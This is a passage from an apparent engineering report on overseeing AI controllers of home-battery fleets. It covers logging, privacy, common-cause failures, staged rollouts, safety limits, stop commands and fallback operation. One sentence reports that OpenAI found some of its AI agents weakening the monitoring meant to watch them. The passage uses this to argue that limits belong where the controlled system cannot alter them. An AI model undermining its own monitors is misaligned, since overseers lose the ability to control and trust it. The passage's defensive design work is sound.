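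Two logging standards are in preparation. According to Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. In June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. CEN lists May 2027 as the European standard's publication date, which would leave companies about six months before the first duties apply. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier international draft, under which logs would include times, component identifiers, error messages, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. A company could reasonably start with these fields now, although the final text may differ.

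### Records from people's homes

Detailed records of a home battery can also reveal the household's habits. A battery that supplies the household's own consumption discharges more when someone cooks dinner and less when the house is empty. Six months of readings taken every five minutes could show when the residents usually get up and which weeks they were on holiday.

The logging articles let other law, especially data protection law, change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* also directs deployers to use the provider's information in their data protection impact assessment, where the law requires one. AESIA advises keeping records for an appropriate period and then deleting them securely. None of these sources specifies which readings a battery company should keep.

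Removing names from the records only partly protects households' privacy. The auditor has to find the record of the household that complained, so somebody must be able to match records to households. The company can replace each address with a random code and have a separate team hold the list that links codes to addresses. Even without the list, someone who knows when a family was away might recognise its pattern of electricity use.

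Collecting less in the first place is often better. The company could keep full records of all disconnections, updates and alarms, and of a few hundred randomly chosen set points a day, and store only daily totals for the rest. The auditor could still estimate the error rate for set points, but a household that disputes a particular evening's discharge might find that the details were not kept. If the controller counts as high-risk, the company should decide what to record when it designs the log, because deleting logs early could breach the six-month rule.

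Hash chains complicate deletion, because removing a household's record would break the chain. The company can avoid this by storing the records separately and chaining only their hashes. It should add a secret random value to each record before hashing it, and delete that value together with the record. Otherwise, someone could discover a deleted temperature by hashing every plausible one and comparing the results with the remaining hash. That hash may still count as personal data if anyone can connect it to the household.

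Access to records matters as much as storing them. An auditor investigating one disconnection needs that battery's readings from the hours around it, not the household's data for the whole summer. Georgiades recommends giving different people different views of the same evidence. The household should also be able to see its own record, since it may know that the battery was in a cool cellar when the main sensor reported 51°C.

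The records also contain information about operators, such as how long each one takes to approve a request after opening it. This helps an auditor spot approvals given without real review, but if managers use it to rank staff, operators can leave each request open longer before approving it.

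## Faults that hit many devices at once

One update to the gateways' software caused the 39 mistaken disconnections. If the company had sent that update to every home, the operator could have faced tens of thousands of wrong proposals instead of 40. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misdirects many devices at once.

In a cascade, one failure triggers the next. If 20,000 batteries drop out and the controller makes the others work harder, some of those may overheat and shut down, which leaves more work for the rest. Synchronised behaviour can cause problems even when no device has failed. Every battery might correctly start charging when the electricity price falls below 10 cents, and together they could overload the local network.

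These faults need different remedies. A company can prevent many common-cause failures by testing a change on a few devices first. Stopping a cascade requires spare capacity or a way to keep one failure from causing the next. Testing individual devices does not help against synchronised behaviour, because each device works as intended.

### Why averages mislead

Reliability engineers often describe shared faults with the beta-factor model, which they devised for small groups of redundant parts, such as a pump and its backup. It splits a device's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part:

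λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the fraction of the failure rate that comes from causes affecting every device together. Suppose each battery fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and β is 1%. The fleet of 100,000 then loses about ten batteries an hour to individual failures. A shared failure happens on average once in a million hours, or about 114 years, but it disables all 100,000 batteries at once.

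| Shared part (β) | Batteries that fail individually, per hour | All 100,000 fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | Never |
| 1% | 9.9 | Once in 114 years |
| 10% | 9 | Once in 11 years |
| 30% | 7 | Once in 4 years |

The long-run average is ten failures an hour in every row, so the company can't use it to work out which row it is in. Experience doesn't help much either, because even if β is 10%, the company has a 92% chance of getting through a year without a shared failure. If each repair takes a day, about 240 batteries will be out of service at any time, and hardly ever more than 300. A company that plans its repair crews and reserve power around those figures will be unprepared for a day when all the batteries fail at once.

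For software, a β of 1% is probably far too low. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so devices that receive the same input will fail in the same way. Suppose the company sends one update a month, and 1% of updates disable every battery, as in the earlier example. Those faulty updates alone would raise β from 1% to about 13% and disable the whole fleet about once every eight years. A shared diagnostic model misses the same faults in every home, and an expired security certificate can lock out every device in the same second.

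Using a second vendor lowers β only if the two vendors don't depend on the same cloud service or the same piece of code. If the company splits its fleet evenly between two independent controllers, each as likely to fail as the original, it will have twice as many incidents, each half as large, so the average number of failed batteries stays the same. The split may still be worthwhile, because a grid that can absorb the sudden loss of 250 MW may not be able to absorb the loss of 500 MW. But the company then has to test, update and explain two systems.

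The model is crude for a fleet because it assumes that a shared fault hits every device, while a real one may hit only those running a certain software version. It also needs a value for β, which nobody can measure until several mass failures have happened. A more practical approach is to list everything the devices share, such as firmware, models, certificates, mobile networks and cloud regions, and count how many devices depend on each.

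### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike could send instructions to all of them at once, as a fleet controller can with batteries or cars.

CrowdStrike's sensor, a program on each computer, looks for signs of an attack by comparing activity with patterns that the company sends out frequently. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of pattern introduced in February 2024. It had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, as it did in all 12 automated test cases and in the first patterns that CrowdStrike released.

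One of the patterns sent on 19 July had a real criterion in the 21st field. The software that checked new patterns passed it because that software was also written for 21 values. When the sensors looked up the 21st value, which did not exist, they read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, it reached computers around the world. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

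CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The patterns skipped these stages because CrowdStrike treated them as configuration data instead of code and wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. A battery company could easily make the same mistake by testing new firmware for weeks but sending a new temperature limit to every home within seconds.

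The review also says that the company relied on its earlier successful releases of this type, of which there had been four. None of the four used the 21st field, so they were not a fair test. Even if they had been, four successes could have ruled out only a failure rate above about 53% with 95% confidence.

A trial on a few ordinary computers would almost certainly have exposed the fault, since the sensor used the new pattern as soon as Windows next reported a message between programs. CrowdStrike now releases patterns in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them. It also made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, which protects computers even if a bad pattern passes every test.

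### Solar panels that switched off together

A power grid's frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. German rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 therefore required small generators, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the frequency rose from the normal 50 Hz to 50.2 Hz. This was harmless while Germany had little solar power, but by 2012 it had about 31 GW, according to Döring of the energy consultancy Ecofys.

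Switching off a few solar panels helps correct a power surplus, but switching them all off at once creates a large shortage. The German economics ministry (BMWi) reports in *Grid-related ancillary services* that about 9 GW of solar power could have disconnected abruptly, while the European grid's reserves could cover a loss of only 3 GW. Döring gives a worst case of 14 GW. The danger was realistic, because the frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz during an Italian blackout in 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006, when there were far fewer panels.

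Every inverter would have been working as the rules required. The simultaneous shutdown could also have started a cascade. The ministry found that wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would disconnect if the frequency then fell to 49.5 Hz.

In July 2012, the German government ordered a retrofit in its *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012). The preferred solution was to make each inverter reduce its output gradually as the frequency rose. Some older inverters on the local low-voltage network could only switch off completely, so installers gave them different cut-off points between 50.25 and 51 Hz. The regulation required these points to be spread evenly across the total power of the affected inverters. With 16 possible settings, 9 GW would drop out in steps of about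 0.56 GW, each small enough for the reserves to cover.

No single organisation could command these inverters, so changing them was slow. The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by FNN, a German forum of grid engineers, estimated that about 315,000 systems needed work and that most of them would need a visit from a technician. It estimated that the work would take about three years and cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system. The study left out systems of 10 kW or less, such as those on most family homes, and the regulation exempted inverters that installers would have had to replace.

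Gradual reduction seems to have worked well. Clean Energy Wire reports that it has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped stabilise the grid's frequency on some occasions.

A battery company can change a setting like this remotely in minutes. That makes a retrofit much cheaper, but it also lets one employee recreate the 50.2 Hz problem in an afternoon by giving every battery the same threshold.

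### The AWS outage

On 19 October 2025, a fault in one database service started a chain of failures at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the failures began in the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find services on the internet.

One AWS program regularly made plans for which servers should answer requests for the database. Three copies of a second program, each in a separate zone, applied these plans. Before starting, each copy checked once that its plan was newer than the one in use. That night, one copy was unusually slow. While it worked, another copy finished applying a newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow copy then replaced the newer plan with its own outdated one, and the other copy deleted that plan because it was too old.

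This left an empty DNS record, so nobody could find the database, and it left the system in a state that none of the three copies could repair. AWS had used three copies so that the work would continue if one failed, but they all had the same flaw, which appeared only because more than one was running.

Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and had restored the record by 2:25 am, about two and a half hours after the failure began. By then other services had failed too:

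- The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs the database for its regular checks on them. When the database came back, this system tried to renew its contact with all the servers at once. The queue was so long that renewals expired before they were complete, and the system had to start them again.
- AWS had no procedure for this situation. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which had recovered by 5:28 am.
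- A backlog of network settings then meant that some new servers went into use before their connections were ready. Automatic health checks failed, and the software removed equipment that was actually working. Engineers turned off part of this automation at 9:36 am.

The disruption ended at 2:20 pm, almost 12 hours after the engineers repaired the original fault. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that small disruptions can spread through a network's dependencies in this way, and that electricity and information technology often carry failures from one kind of infrastructure to another.

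Connected devices that needed the database lost service even if nothing was wrong with them. If the battery company had kept its plans there, its controller would have lost access to them for more than two hours, even though servers already running stayed up. The outage was a cascade for AWS, but for the battery company it would have been a common-cause failure, because one outside fault would have affected all 100,000 homes.

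### The stoppage in Wuhan

A mass stoppage of driverless taxis in 2026 is harder to classify. On the evening of 31 March, cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. At least 100 cars were affected, according to a traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm and said nobody was injured, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some passengers reportedly spent nearly two hours in their cars.

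It is very unlikely that so many cars stopped on the same evening by coincidence, but the shared cause is uncertain. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud and stopped where they were as a precaution. Baidu had still not published a specific cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the cars did lose contact with the cloud, this was a common-cause failure in which the cars reacted in the same way at the same time. Stopping may be reasonable for one car that loses its connection, but 100 cars stopping on main roads at once can block a city's traffic, much as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

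The consequences spread beyond Baidu. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China had suspended new robotaxi licences. By July, China had authorised them again, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that in late November Baidu was road-testing in one Wuhan district to prepare for a phased return of commercial service.

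### Trying a change on part of the fleet

In a staged rollout, a company sends a change to a small part of the fleet first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. If a defect breaks a fraction p of devices, the chance that at least one of n trial devices breaks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A defect that breaks every device will show up in the first one tested. But if it breaks one device in 1,000, a trial of 100 devices has only a 9.5% chance of revealing it. With 3,000 devices, the chance is 95%.

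The company also has to notice the failure. At the ordinary failure rate, 3,000 batteries produce about seven failures a day, so three more caused by the update could easily go unnoticed. If the defect appears as soon as the update is installed, the company can check the first ten minutes, when only 0.05 ordinary failures are expected and three would be a clear warning. For slower defects, it can compare the trial group with a similar group that did not receive the update.

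The battery company might update 100 homes on the first day, extend the update to 3,000 on the second, to 20,000 a week later and to the rest a week after that. If the update disabled every battery it reached and the company stopped after the first day, it would pay $20,000 for 100 technician visits instead of $20 million for the whole fleet. The company should decide beforehand how many failures will halt the rollout, because a team that is behind schedule will be tempted to explain them away.

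Some faults appear too late for a staged rollout to catch them. For example, a counter that records milliseconds in 32 bits reaches its limit after 49.7 days. If that crashes the battery's software, the update will reach the whole fleet in just over two weeks without any sign of trouble. The staged rollout still helps a little, because the batteries will also fail in stages. The first 100 will crash about eight days before the group of 17,000 and about 15 days before the last 80,000, which may give engineers time to correct the fault.

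A trial in randomly chosen homes can also miss rare configurations. If 500 of the 100,000 homes have an old type of gateway, a trial of 100 homes has a 61% chance of including none of them. The company should therefore choose some trial homes from every combination of hardware and software it knows about, and include different climates and ways of using the battery. Volunteers are convenient for a first trial, but they may have newer equipment and better internet connections than most customers.

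The most serious harms that small trials miss are those that appear only when the whole fleet acts. A hundred batteries responding to the same price deliver 0.5 MW, too little to noticeably affect the grid, but the full fleet delivers 500 MW. No trial of 100 inverters would have revealed the 50.2 Hz problem. To find such effects, engineers have to add up what all the devices would do in the same situation, or simulate the fleet together with the grid.

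### Keeping devices out of step

A random delay is a simple way to stop devices acting together. If all 100,000 batteries begin to discharge at exactly 6 pm, the grid gains 500 MW within seconds. If each one waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, the power rises by about 50 MW a minute. The delay need not reduce sales, because each battery in the earlier example had two hours, from 6 to 8 pm, to sell 8 kWh, which takes 96 minutes at 5 kW.

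Delays are just as useful after an outage. Suppose the company's server can handle 500 logins a second, and all 100,000 gateways try to reconnect as soon as the network returns. The server would need 200 seconds to accept them all. If each gateway gives up after 30 seconds and tries again, only about 15,000 will get through on the first attempt, and the server may then waste time on requests the others have abandoned. AWS's server management system got stuck in a similar way. Spreading the logins randomly over ten minutes would reduce them to about 167 a second, well within the server's capacity.

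A fixed delay doesn't work, because devices that all wait exactly 30 seconds will still act together. Random delays can also fail if every device runs the same software and starts its random number generator from the same seed, because the devices will all choose the same delay. Engineers can prevent this by including each device's serial number in the seed, and they should check the spread of delays across a large group.

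Some actions are too urgent to delay. Batteries that support the grid's frequency can't wait several minutes, so they need a gradual response or different thresholds, like those used in the German inverters. An overheating battery should disconnect immediately, even if many others are doing the same.

### Models that drift

A model drifts when it becomes less accurate because conditions have changed since its training. Drift can happen without an update, so a staged rollout doesn't protect against it.

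Drift can affect some sites and not others. Suppose the diagnostic model wrongly flags 1% of healthy batteries a day, and an unusually hot summer raises this to 10% in a region with 5,000 homes. False alarms in that region rise from about 50 a day to 500. Across the whole fleet, the rate rises only from 1% to 1.45%, which might look like a slight general decline. The company should therefore track errors separately by region, battery model, age and software version. In very small groups, it can take weeks to tell a real change from chance, because 50 homes would normally produce only one false alarm every two days.

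Retraining the model on data from the hot region may solve the problem there but make it worse elsewhere. The company could give each region its own model, which also reduces the number of homes that one faulty model can affect. But 20 regional models need 20 sets of tests, and an auditor has to know which model made a particular decision. A single model that accounts for outdoor temperature may be easier to manage, if its training data include enough hot days. Either way, the retrained model is a new version and needs its own staged rollout.

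Drift can also affect the whole fleet at once. If the company installed most of its batteries within two or three years, they will reach an age not covered by the model's training data at about the same time. Comparing regions won't reveal this, because the model's performance will decline in all of them together. The alarms may not reveal it either, because a model that no longer detects faults in old batteries will raise fewer alarms. The company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as a monthly test of a few hundred randomly chosen batteries, including ones the model classifies as healthy. It can do much of this remotely by fully charging and discharging each battery and measuring how much energy it delivers, as long as the household agrees and doesn't need its backup power that day.

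## Automatic limits and safe fallback

Staged rollouts and drift checks reduce the number of bad commands, but some will still get through. An engineered limit can keep a bad command from doing serious harm even if nobody recognises it as bad. For example, a battery's own control board can block any command to discharge below a 20% reserve, whether it comes from a faulty optimiser or an attacker.

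Limits like this could replace human approval for many decisions. The argument for replacing it has four premises:

1. Engineers can list the harmful states in advance.
2. Sensors can show that a device is approaching one of them early enough to act.
3. A mechanism independent of the controller can keep the device out of them.
4. As long as the device stays out of them, the controller's mistakes are tolerable.

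If all four are true, an operator who approves each command adds little except delay.

### How far the premises hold

Listing every harmful state is hard. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that complex infrastructure will always produce surprises, even with better technology. They include among these surprises things that people know about but don't recognise as risks. The German rule that required solar panels to switch off at 50.2 Hz fits that description. The rule was itself an automatic limit, and it became dangerous only because so many inverters followed it.

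Engineers can avoid part of this problem by listing harmful states instead of their causes. A temperature limit works whether the heat comes from a bad set point, a blocked vent or the weather. But this approach covers only harms that a sensor can measure, and no sensor in a home battery can detect that someone in the house depends on a breathing machine.

An automatic cut-off has to allow for delays in measurement and response. Suppose battery cells become dangerous at 65°C, can warm by another 4°C after the current stops, and can warm by 1°C between two checks. The cut-off then has to be set at 60°C. It also needs up-to-date readings, because it will never act if a gateway keeps repeating an old reading from when the cells were cool.

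A limiter loses its independence if it shares a sensor, a server or a password with the controller, because both can then fail together. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them, which illustrates why a limit should be kept where the system it constrains can't change it. The limiter must also be strong enough to prevent the harm it guards against. A cell with an internal short circuit can keep heating itself after the battery disconnects, so preventing that fire requires a better cell or casing.

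Mistakes within the limits can still be expensive. In the earlier example, a wrong set point wasted 12.5 cents. If 1% of the 28.8 million daily set points are wrong, the company loses $36,000 a day without breaking any limit. Checking every set point by hand would cost far more, so the company needs a better controller, and audits to find where the current one goes wrong.

The argument is therefore most convincing for physical hazards that can be measured clearly, such as heat or excessive power, and weakest for diagnoses, because a limit cannot establish whether a particular battery is faulty. The company could still limit the damage from wrong diagnoses by letting the controller disconnect up to 50 batteries an hour by itself and requiring approval for any more. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky (2026) similarly recommends that broadband operators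 cap what an AI agent can do before a person signs off.

### Bounds, filters and backup controllers

The simplest limit is a bound on each command, such as a maximum of 5 kW. A rate limit restricts how quickly the command may change, for example to 1 kW a minute. Engineers must decide whether the device should reject a command that breaks the bound or reduce it to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a battery expects commands in kilowatts, but the controller works in watts and sends 2,000 for 2 kW. Reducing the command to 5 kW would run the battery at full power because of an obvious error, so it is better to reject the command and keep the previous set point.

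Fixed bounds have to suit the worst case, which makes them too strict the rest of the time. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), warns that simple limits can restrict a learned controller so much that it merely imitates the limiter. The company would then get no benefit from the AI it paid for.

An action filter is more flexible. It checks each proposed action against the current state of the device and replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. One way to define "safe" is with a barrier function, h, which measures the distance to the limit. For a temperature limit of 60°C, h is 60 minus the temperature. The filter permits an action only if

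h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ is the largest share of the remaining margin that the device may use up in one step. With γ = 0.1 and five-minute steps, a battery at 50°C has a margin of 10°C and may warm by 1°C. Suppose discharging at 5 kW would warm it by 1.5°C, and that the heat rises with the square of the power. The filter would then reduce the command to 4 kW, which warms it by 0.96°C. At 40°C it would have allowed the full 5 kW, and at 58°C it would allow only about 1.8 kW. Since each step uses up only a tenth of the margin, the battery never reaches 60°C.

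That guarantee depends on the heating formula being accurate. If leaves block the vent and 4 kW warms the battery by 3°C, the filter will allow too much power. The fixed 60°C cut-off therefore has to remain as a backup.

A third approach is to keep a backup controller ready. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the device. A much simpler, thoroughly verified controller takes over before the device reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the older, well-tried control laws of the 747. TR 5469 describes the same arrangement without calling it Simplex, and adds that the backup can be as basic as switching off the power.

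Deciding when to switch to the fallback is the difficult part. A monitor can check the device's state, the controller's outputs or the controller's inputs. Checking inputs is useful because a learned model may behave badly on data unlike its training data, but checking each input separately is unlikely to be enough. For example, a monitor that checks only the range of each value would accept data showing a week-old battery with 3,000 charge cycles, because each value is plausible on its own.

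### A limit for the whole fleet

Suppose the battery company agrees with the grid operator to change its fleet's output by no more than 20 MW a minute. No single battery can enforce this limit, because it has data only on its own power and can't detect whether it is the only one starting or one of 100,000.

The company could give each battery an equal share of the limit, or 0.2 kW a minute per battery. The fleet would then always comply, but every battery would need 25 minutes to reach full power, even if all the others were idle. Batteries would also respond far too slowly when a household switched on a kettle.

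A better solution is a fleet limiter, a separate program between the controller and the gateways. It adds up the changes the controller requests and releases only as many as the limit allows. The limit allows 4,000 batteries a minute to go from idle to 5 kW, or 2,000 to go from full discharge to full charge, so the whole fleet takes 25 minutes to start and 50 minutes to reverse.

The slower start, like a random delay, doesn't have to reduce sales. If the limiter releases groups of 4,000 from 6:00 to 6:24 pm, the last group can still sell its 8 kWh by 8 pm. The fleet's output then falls as gradually as it rose.

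The limiter has to add up the output planned for each future minute, not just count messages. Otherwise the controller could spend an hour sending plans that all start the batteries at 6 pm. The message rate would look harmless, but the grid would gain 500 MW within seconds.

To make the limiter hard to bypass, the company can run it on separate servers and have each gateway accept only commands digitally signed by the limiter. The controller can then request a change but can't make it alone. Engineers who update the controller should not be able to change the limit in the same release.

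Some changes in output don't come from the controller. A battery that reaches 60°C disconnects without waiting for a command, as it should. The company can set aside part of the limit for such cases. A reserve of 2 MW a minute covers 400 batteries disconnecting from full power. If more disconnect, the limiter can hold back other commands that would change the total in the same direction. Responses to grid frequency have to be faster than 20 MW a minute, so they need their own limits, agreed in advance.

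The limiter has no data on other companies' fleets. If five companies each keep to 20 MW a minute and all respond to the same price, the grid still has to absorb 100 MW a minute. Only the grid operator can set a limit for all of them together.

### Functional safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems and defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. The battery's 60°C cut-off is a safety function for overheating, but not for a sudden loss of grid power.

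IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how reliably they must work. At safety integrity level 2, for example, a rarely needed function must fail less than 1% of the times it is needed. Under the standard, engineers should first make the equipment inherently safer, then add protective devices, and only then rely on information for users.

The standard predates modern machine learning, and TR 5469 tries to connect the two. It says that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to whether engineers can show that the technology has the necessary properties. Existing standards are enough for the first class, and the second needs additional methods. For the third, no adequate methods were known when ISO and IEC published the report. Deep learning models usually belong to the second or third class.

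TR 5469 also sorts AI by how it is used, from software that makes decisions within a safety function to software separated well enough that it can't affect one. In the separated case, the existing standards apply whatever the type of AI, which is a strong practical reason to keep safety functions separate. If the 60°C cut-off runs on its own chip with its own sensor, engineers can verify a few lines of simple logic without having to prove anything about the optimiser.

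Software that is separate from the safety function can still affect how often that function is needed, and TR 5469 has a category for this. Suppose that 50 batteries a year overheat enough to need the cut-off, and that the cut-off fails once in 100 times. The fleet then averages one uncontrolled case every two years. If a new optimiser works the batteries harder and 500 a year overheat, the average rises to five a year, even though the safety function has not changed. The company should therefore track how often its cut-offs act and treat an increase as a fault in the controller.

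*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the idea of separation to cars. It proposes a monitor that detects when an AI component has failed without raising an alarm and then puts the car in a safe state. The paper argues that engineers could use the monitor to build a safety case under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, even if the AI can fail. The reasoning is sound, but engineers would have to prove that the monitor recognises failures that the AI does not.

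TR 5469 is still current. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. According to the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements, including for the use of conventional safety functions around an AI system. Part 2 will give guidance, as BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* explains, and Part 3 will give examples. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute.

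### Learned controllers within limits

In the best-known early case, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced in August 2018 that AI was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. An earlier version had only recommended actions for operators to carry out. Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and chose the best one that met its safety constraints. The local control system then checked the instruction against a separate set of constraints. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and ordinary rules would take over smoothly.

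Google reported that savings in cooling energy grew from 12% to about 30% over roughly nine months, even though it had deliberately confined the AI to a narrow operating range. In 2022, Google and DeepMind published results from tests of learned control with the equipment maker Trane in two buildings outside Google, where the savings were about 9% and 13%. Because the buildings and baselines differed, the lower figures don't show that the method had become worse, but they are a reason not to expect 30% everywhere.

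In 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that a learning system had controlled a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant by itself for 35 days. Experienced staff had been adjusting the valves by hand because ordinary automation could not handle the task. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, adopted the system permanently in 2023, and Yokogawa reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. The agents that Yokogawa later installed at Aramco's gas plant also work alongside separate safety functions.

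Rockwell Automation describes automated control of the air supply at a water agency's treatment plant, where staff had regularly needed to take over from the previous system. The new control is expected to save 960 kWh a day, or $42,000 a year, and lowering the target for oxygen in the water could save another 1,370 kWh a day.

The companies that built or sold these systems published all these results. The results are good evidence that a learned controller can run a process and save energy within limits. They provide much less evidence about the limits themselves, because a plant can run for a year without reaching the conditions in which its limits matter. A battery company that buys such a system should ask how often the limits overrode the AI and what happened next.

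### When stopping is dangerous

A safe state is the condition a device enters when it can't continue normally. For a single machine this is often "off", but switching off a whole fleet can be the most dangerous option. If all 100,000 batteries stop while they are discharging, the grid loses 500 MW in seconds. The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan caused a similar problem on the roads.

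A safe state also depends on the hazard. The table gives reasonable responses for the battery fleet.

| Problem | Response if it affects one battery | Response if it affects the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Follow the stored plan, then stop | Follow the stored plan, then reduce power by 0.2 kW a minute |
| Implausible price | Stay idle | Hold the present output, then change gradually to a simple timetable |
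| Main sensor too hot, second sensor normal | Stop charging and discharging, keep backup power available | Do the same in groups, within the 20 MW limit, and look for a shared fault |
| Both sensors too hot | Disconnect immediately | Disconnect immediately and warn the grid operator |

The equal share of 0.2 kW a minute is too restrictive for daily operation but useful after a lost connection, because the fleet limiter can't coordinate batteries it can't reach. If each battery reduces its power at that rate, the fleet stays within 20 MW a minute without any communication.

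A battery that loses its connection cannot detect whether the rest of the fleet has lost it too. It should therefore respond in a way that would be safe if every other battery did the same, unless there is an immediate danger in its own house.

### Stop commands and queued tasks

Pressing "stop" may only prevent the controller from making new decisions. Thousands of earlier commands may still be waiting in message queues, batteries may hold plans for the next 24 hours, and an AI agent may already have booked repairs in another company's system. Tsipursky makes this point for water utilities in a November 2026 Water Online column, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*.

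A command sent before the stop but delivered after it can restart the battery. Engineers can prevent this by giving every command a series number. Pressing "stop" begins a new series, and each gateway that has received the stop rejects commands from earlier series.

A gateway that is offline will not receive the stop command. The company can deal with this by making permissions expire. Suppose a battery may follow its plan for only 15 minutes unless the fleet limiter renews its permission. The operator can then stop the fleet by ending the renewals, and even a battery that has lost its connection will begin to reduce its power within 15 minutes. It can discharge at most 1.25 kWh in that time.

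Short permissions make the stop faster but leave the fleet more exposed to network faults. With a 15-minute permission, every battery would stop following its plan during a 20-minute cloud outage. A permission of several hours would last through the outage, but a bad plan could also run for that long. The company might use short permissions for unusual commands and long ones for simple, well-tested plans.

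Some tasks should not stop halfway. Interrupting a battery's firmware update could leave the battery unusable, so the software should finish the installation or restore the old version. The operator also needs separate commands for holding the fleet at its current output and for reducing its output to zero, since these have very different effects on the grid.

Tsipursky's suggestion to start with a failed stop command is good, because a test in which everything works shows little. The company could cut the connection to 100 test batteries, send a stop command and measure how long each one keeps running. It should then count the batteries still running across the fleet. If 99.5% of them stop, the other 500 still deliver 2.5 MW at full power.

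### Running without the controller

Once the controller has stopped, something else has to run the devices. CISA and ASD's ACSC say any process using AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. They also advise operators to set thresholds for reverting in advance, such as minimum performance, and to plan how staff would bypass or replace the AI system.

For the battery company, traditional automation could be a timetable, stored in each battery, for charging at night and selling power between 6 and 8 pm until only the reserve is left. In the earlier example, each battery earned $2.40 an evening. If the timetable earns 80% of that, reverting the whole fleet costs $48,000 an evening, far less than the $20 million that a fleet-wide failure could cost in technician visits. Working out this cost beforehand makes it easier for an operator to revert early when something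 looks wrong.

The fallback timetable has to start from whatever the batteries are doing when it takes over, or the switch will cause a jump in power. A timetable that nobody has used for three years may also contain old electricity prices or fail on newer batteries. To find such faults, the company could run a different 1% of its fleet on the timetable each day, which would cost about $480. This would also show how much more the company earns by using the optimiser.

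Manual operation is much less certain. The industrial security survey that SANS (2026) presented on 10 November asked practitioners whether their critical operations could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, without central control. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of the 696 respondents said they were fully capable of this, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

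Senior executives were far more confident. SANS asked them separately what would happen if an attacker fully compromised their company's office systems. All who answered expected production to continue, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not say how many executives replied. Several of the survey's seven sponsors sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

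The answers are opinions about an ability few organisations have tried out. Only 29% of respondents test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Only 58% of the executives' programmes require plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to do the manual work, to attend the exercises. In 2023, SANS found that 56% had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. Having such a plan is less demanding than running by hand for more than 48 hours, so the two figures don't show a decline.

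Manual operation also depends on people who know how to do it. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

Staff can't run a large fleet by hand the way they can run a factory. If the battery company had 100 technicians and each visited eight homes a day, they would need 125 days to reach every battery. Staff could operate a few hundred important sites, such as clinics and large apartment buildings, and leave the rest on the timetable. Households can take over their own batteries, but only if the unit itself has a switch. An app that sends commands through the company's cloud will probably fail when the controller does.

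## Responsibility and legal duties

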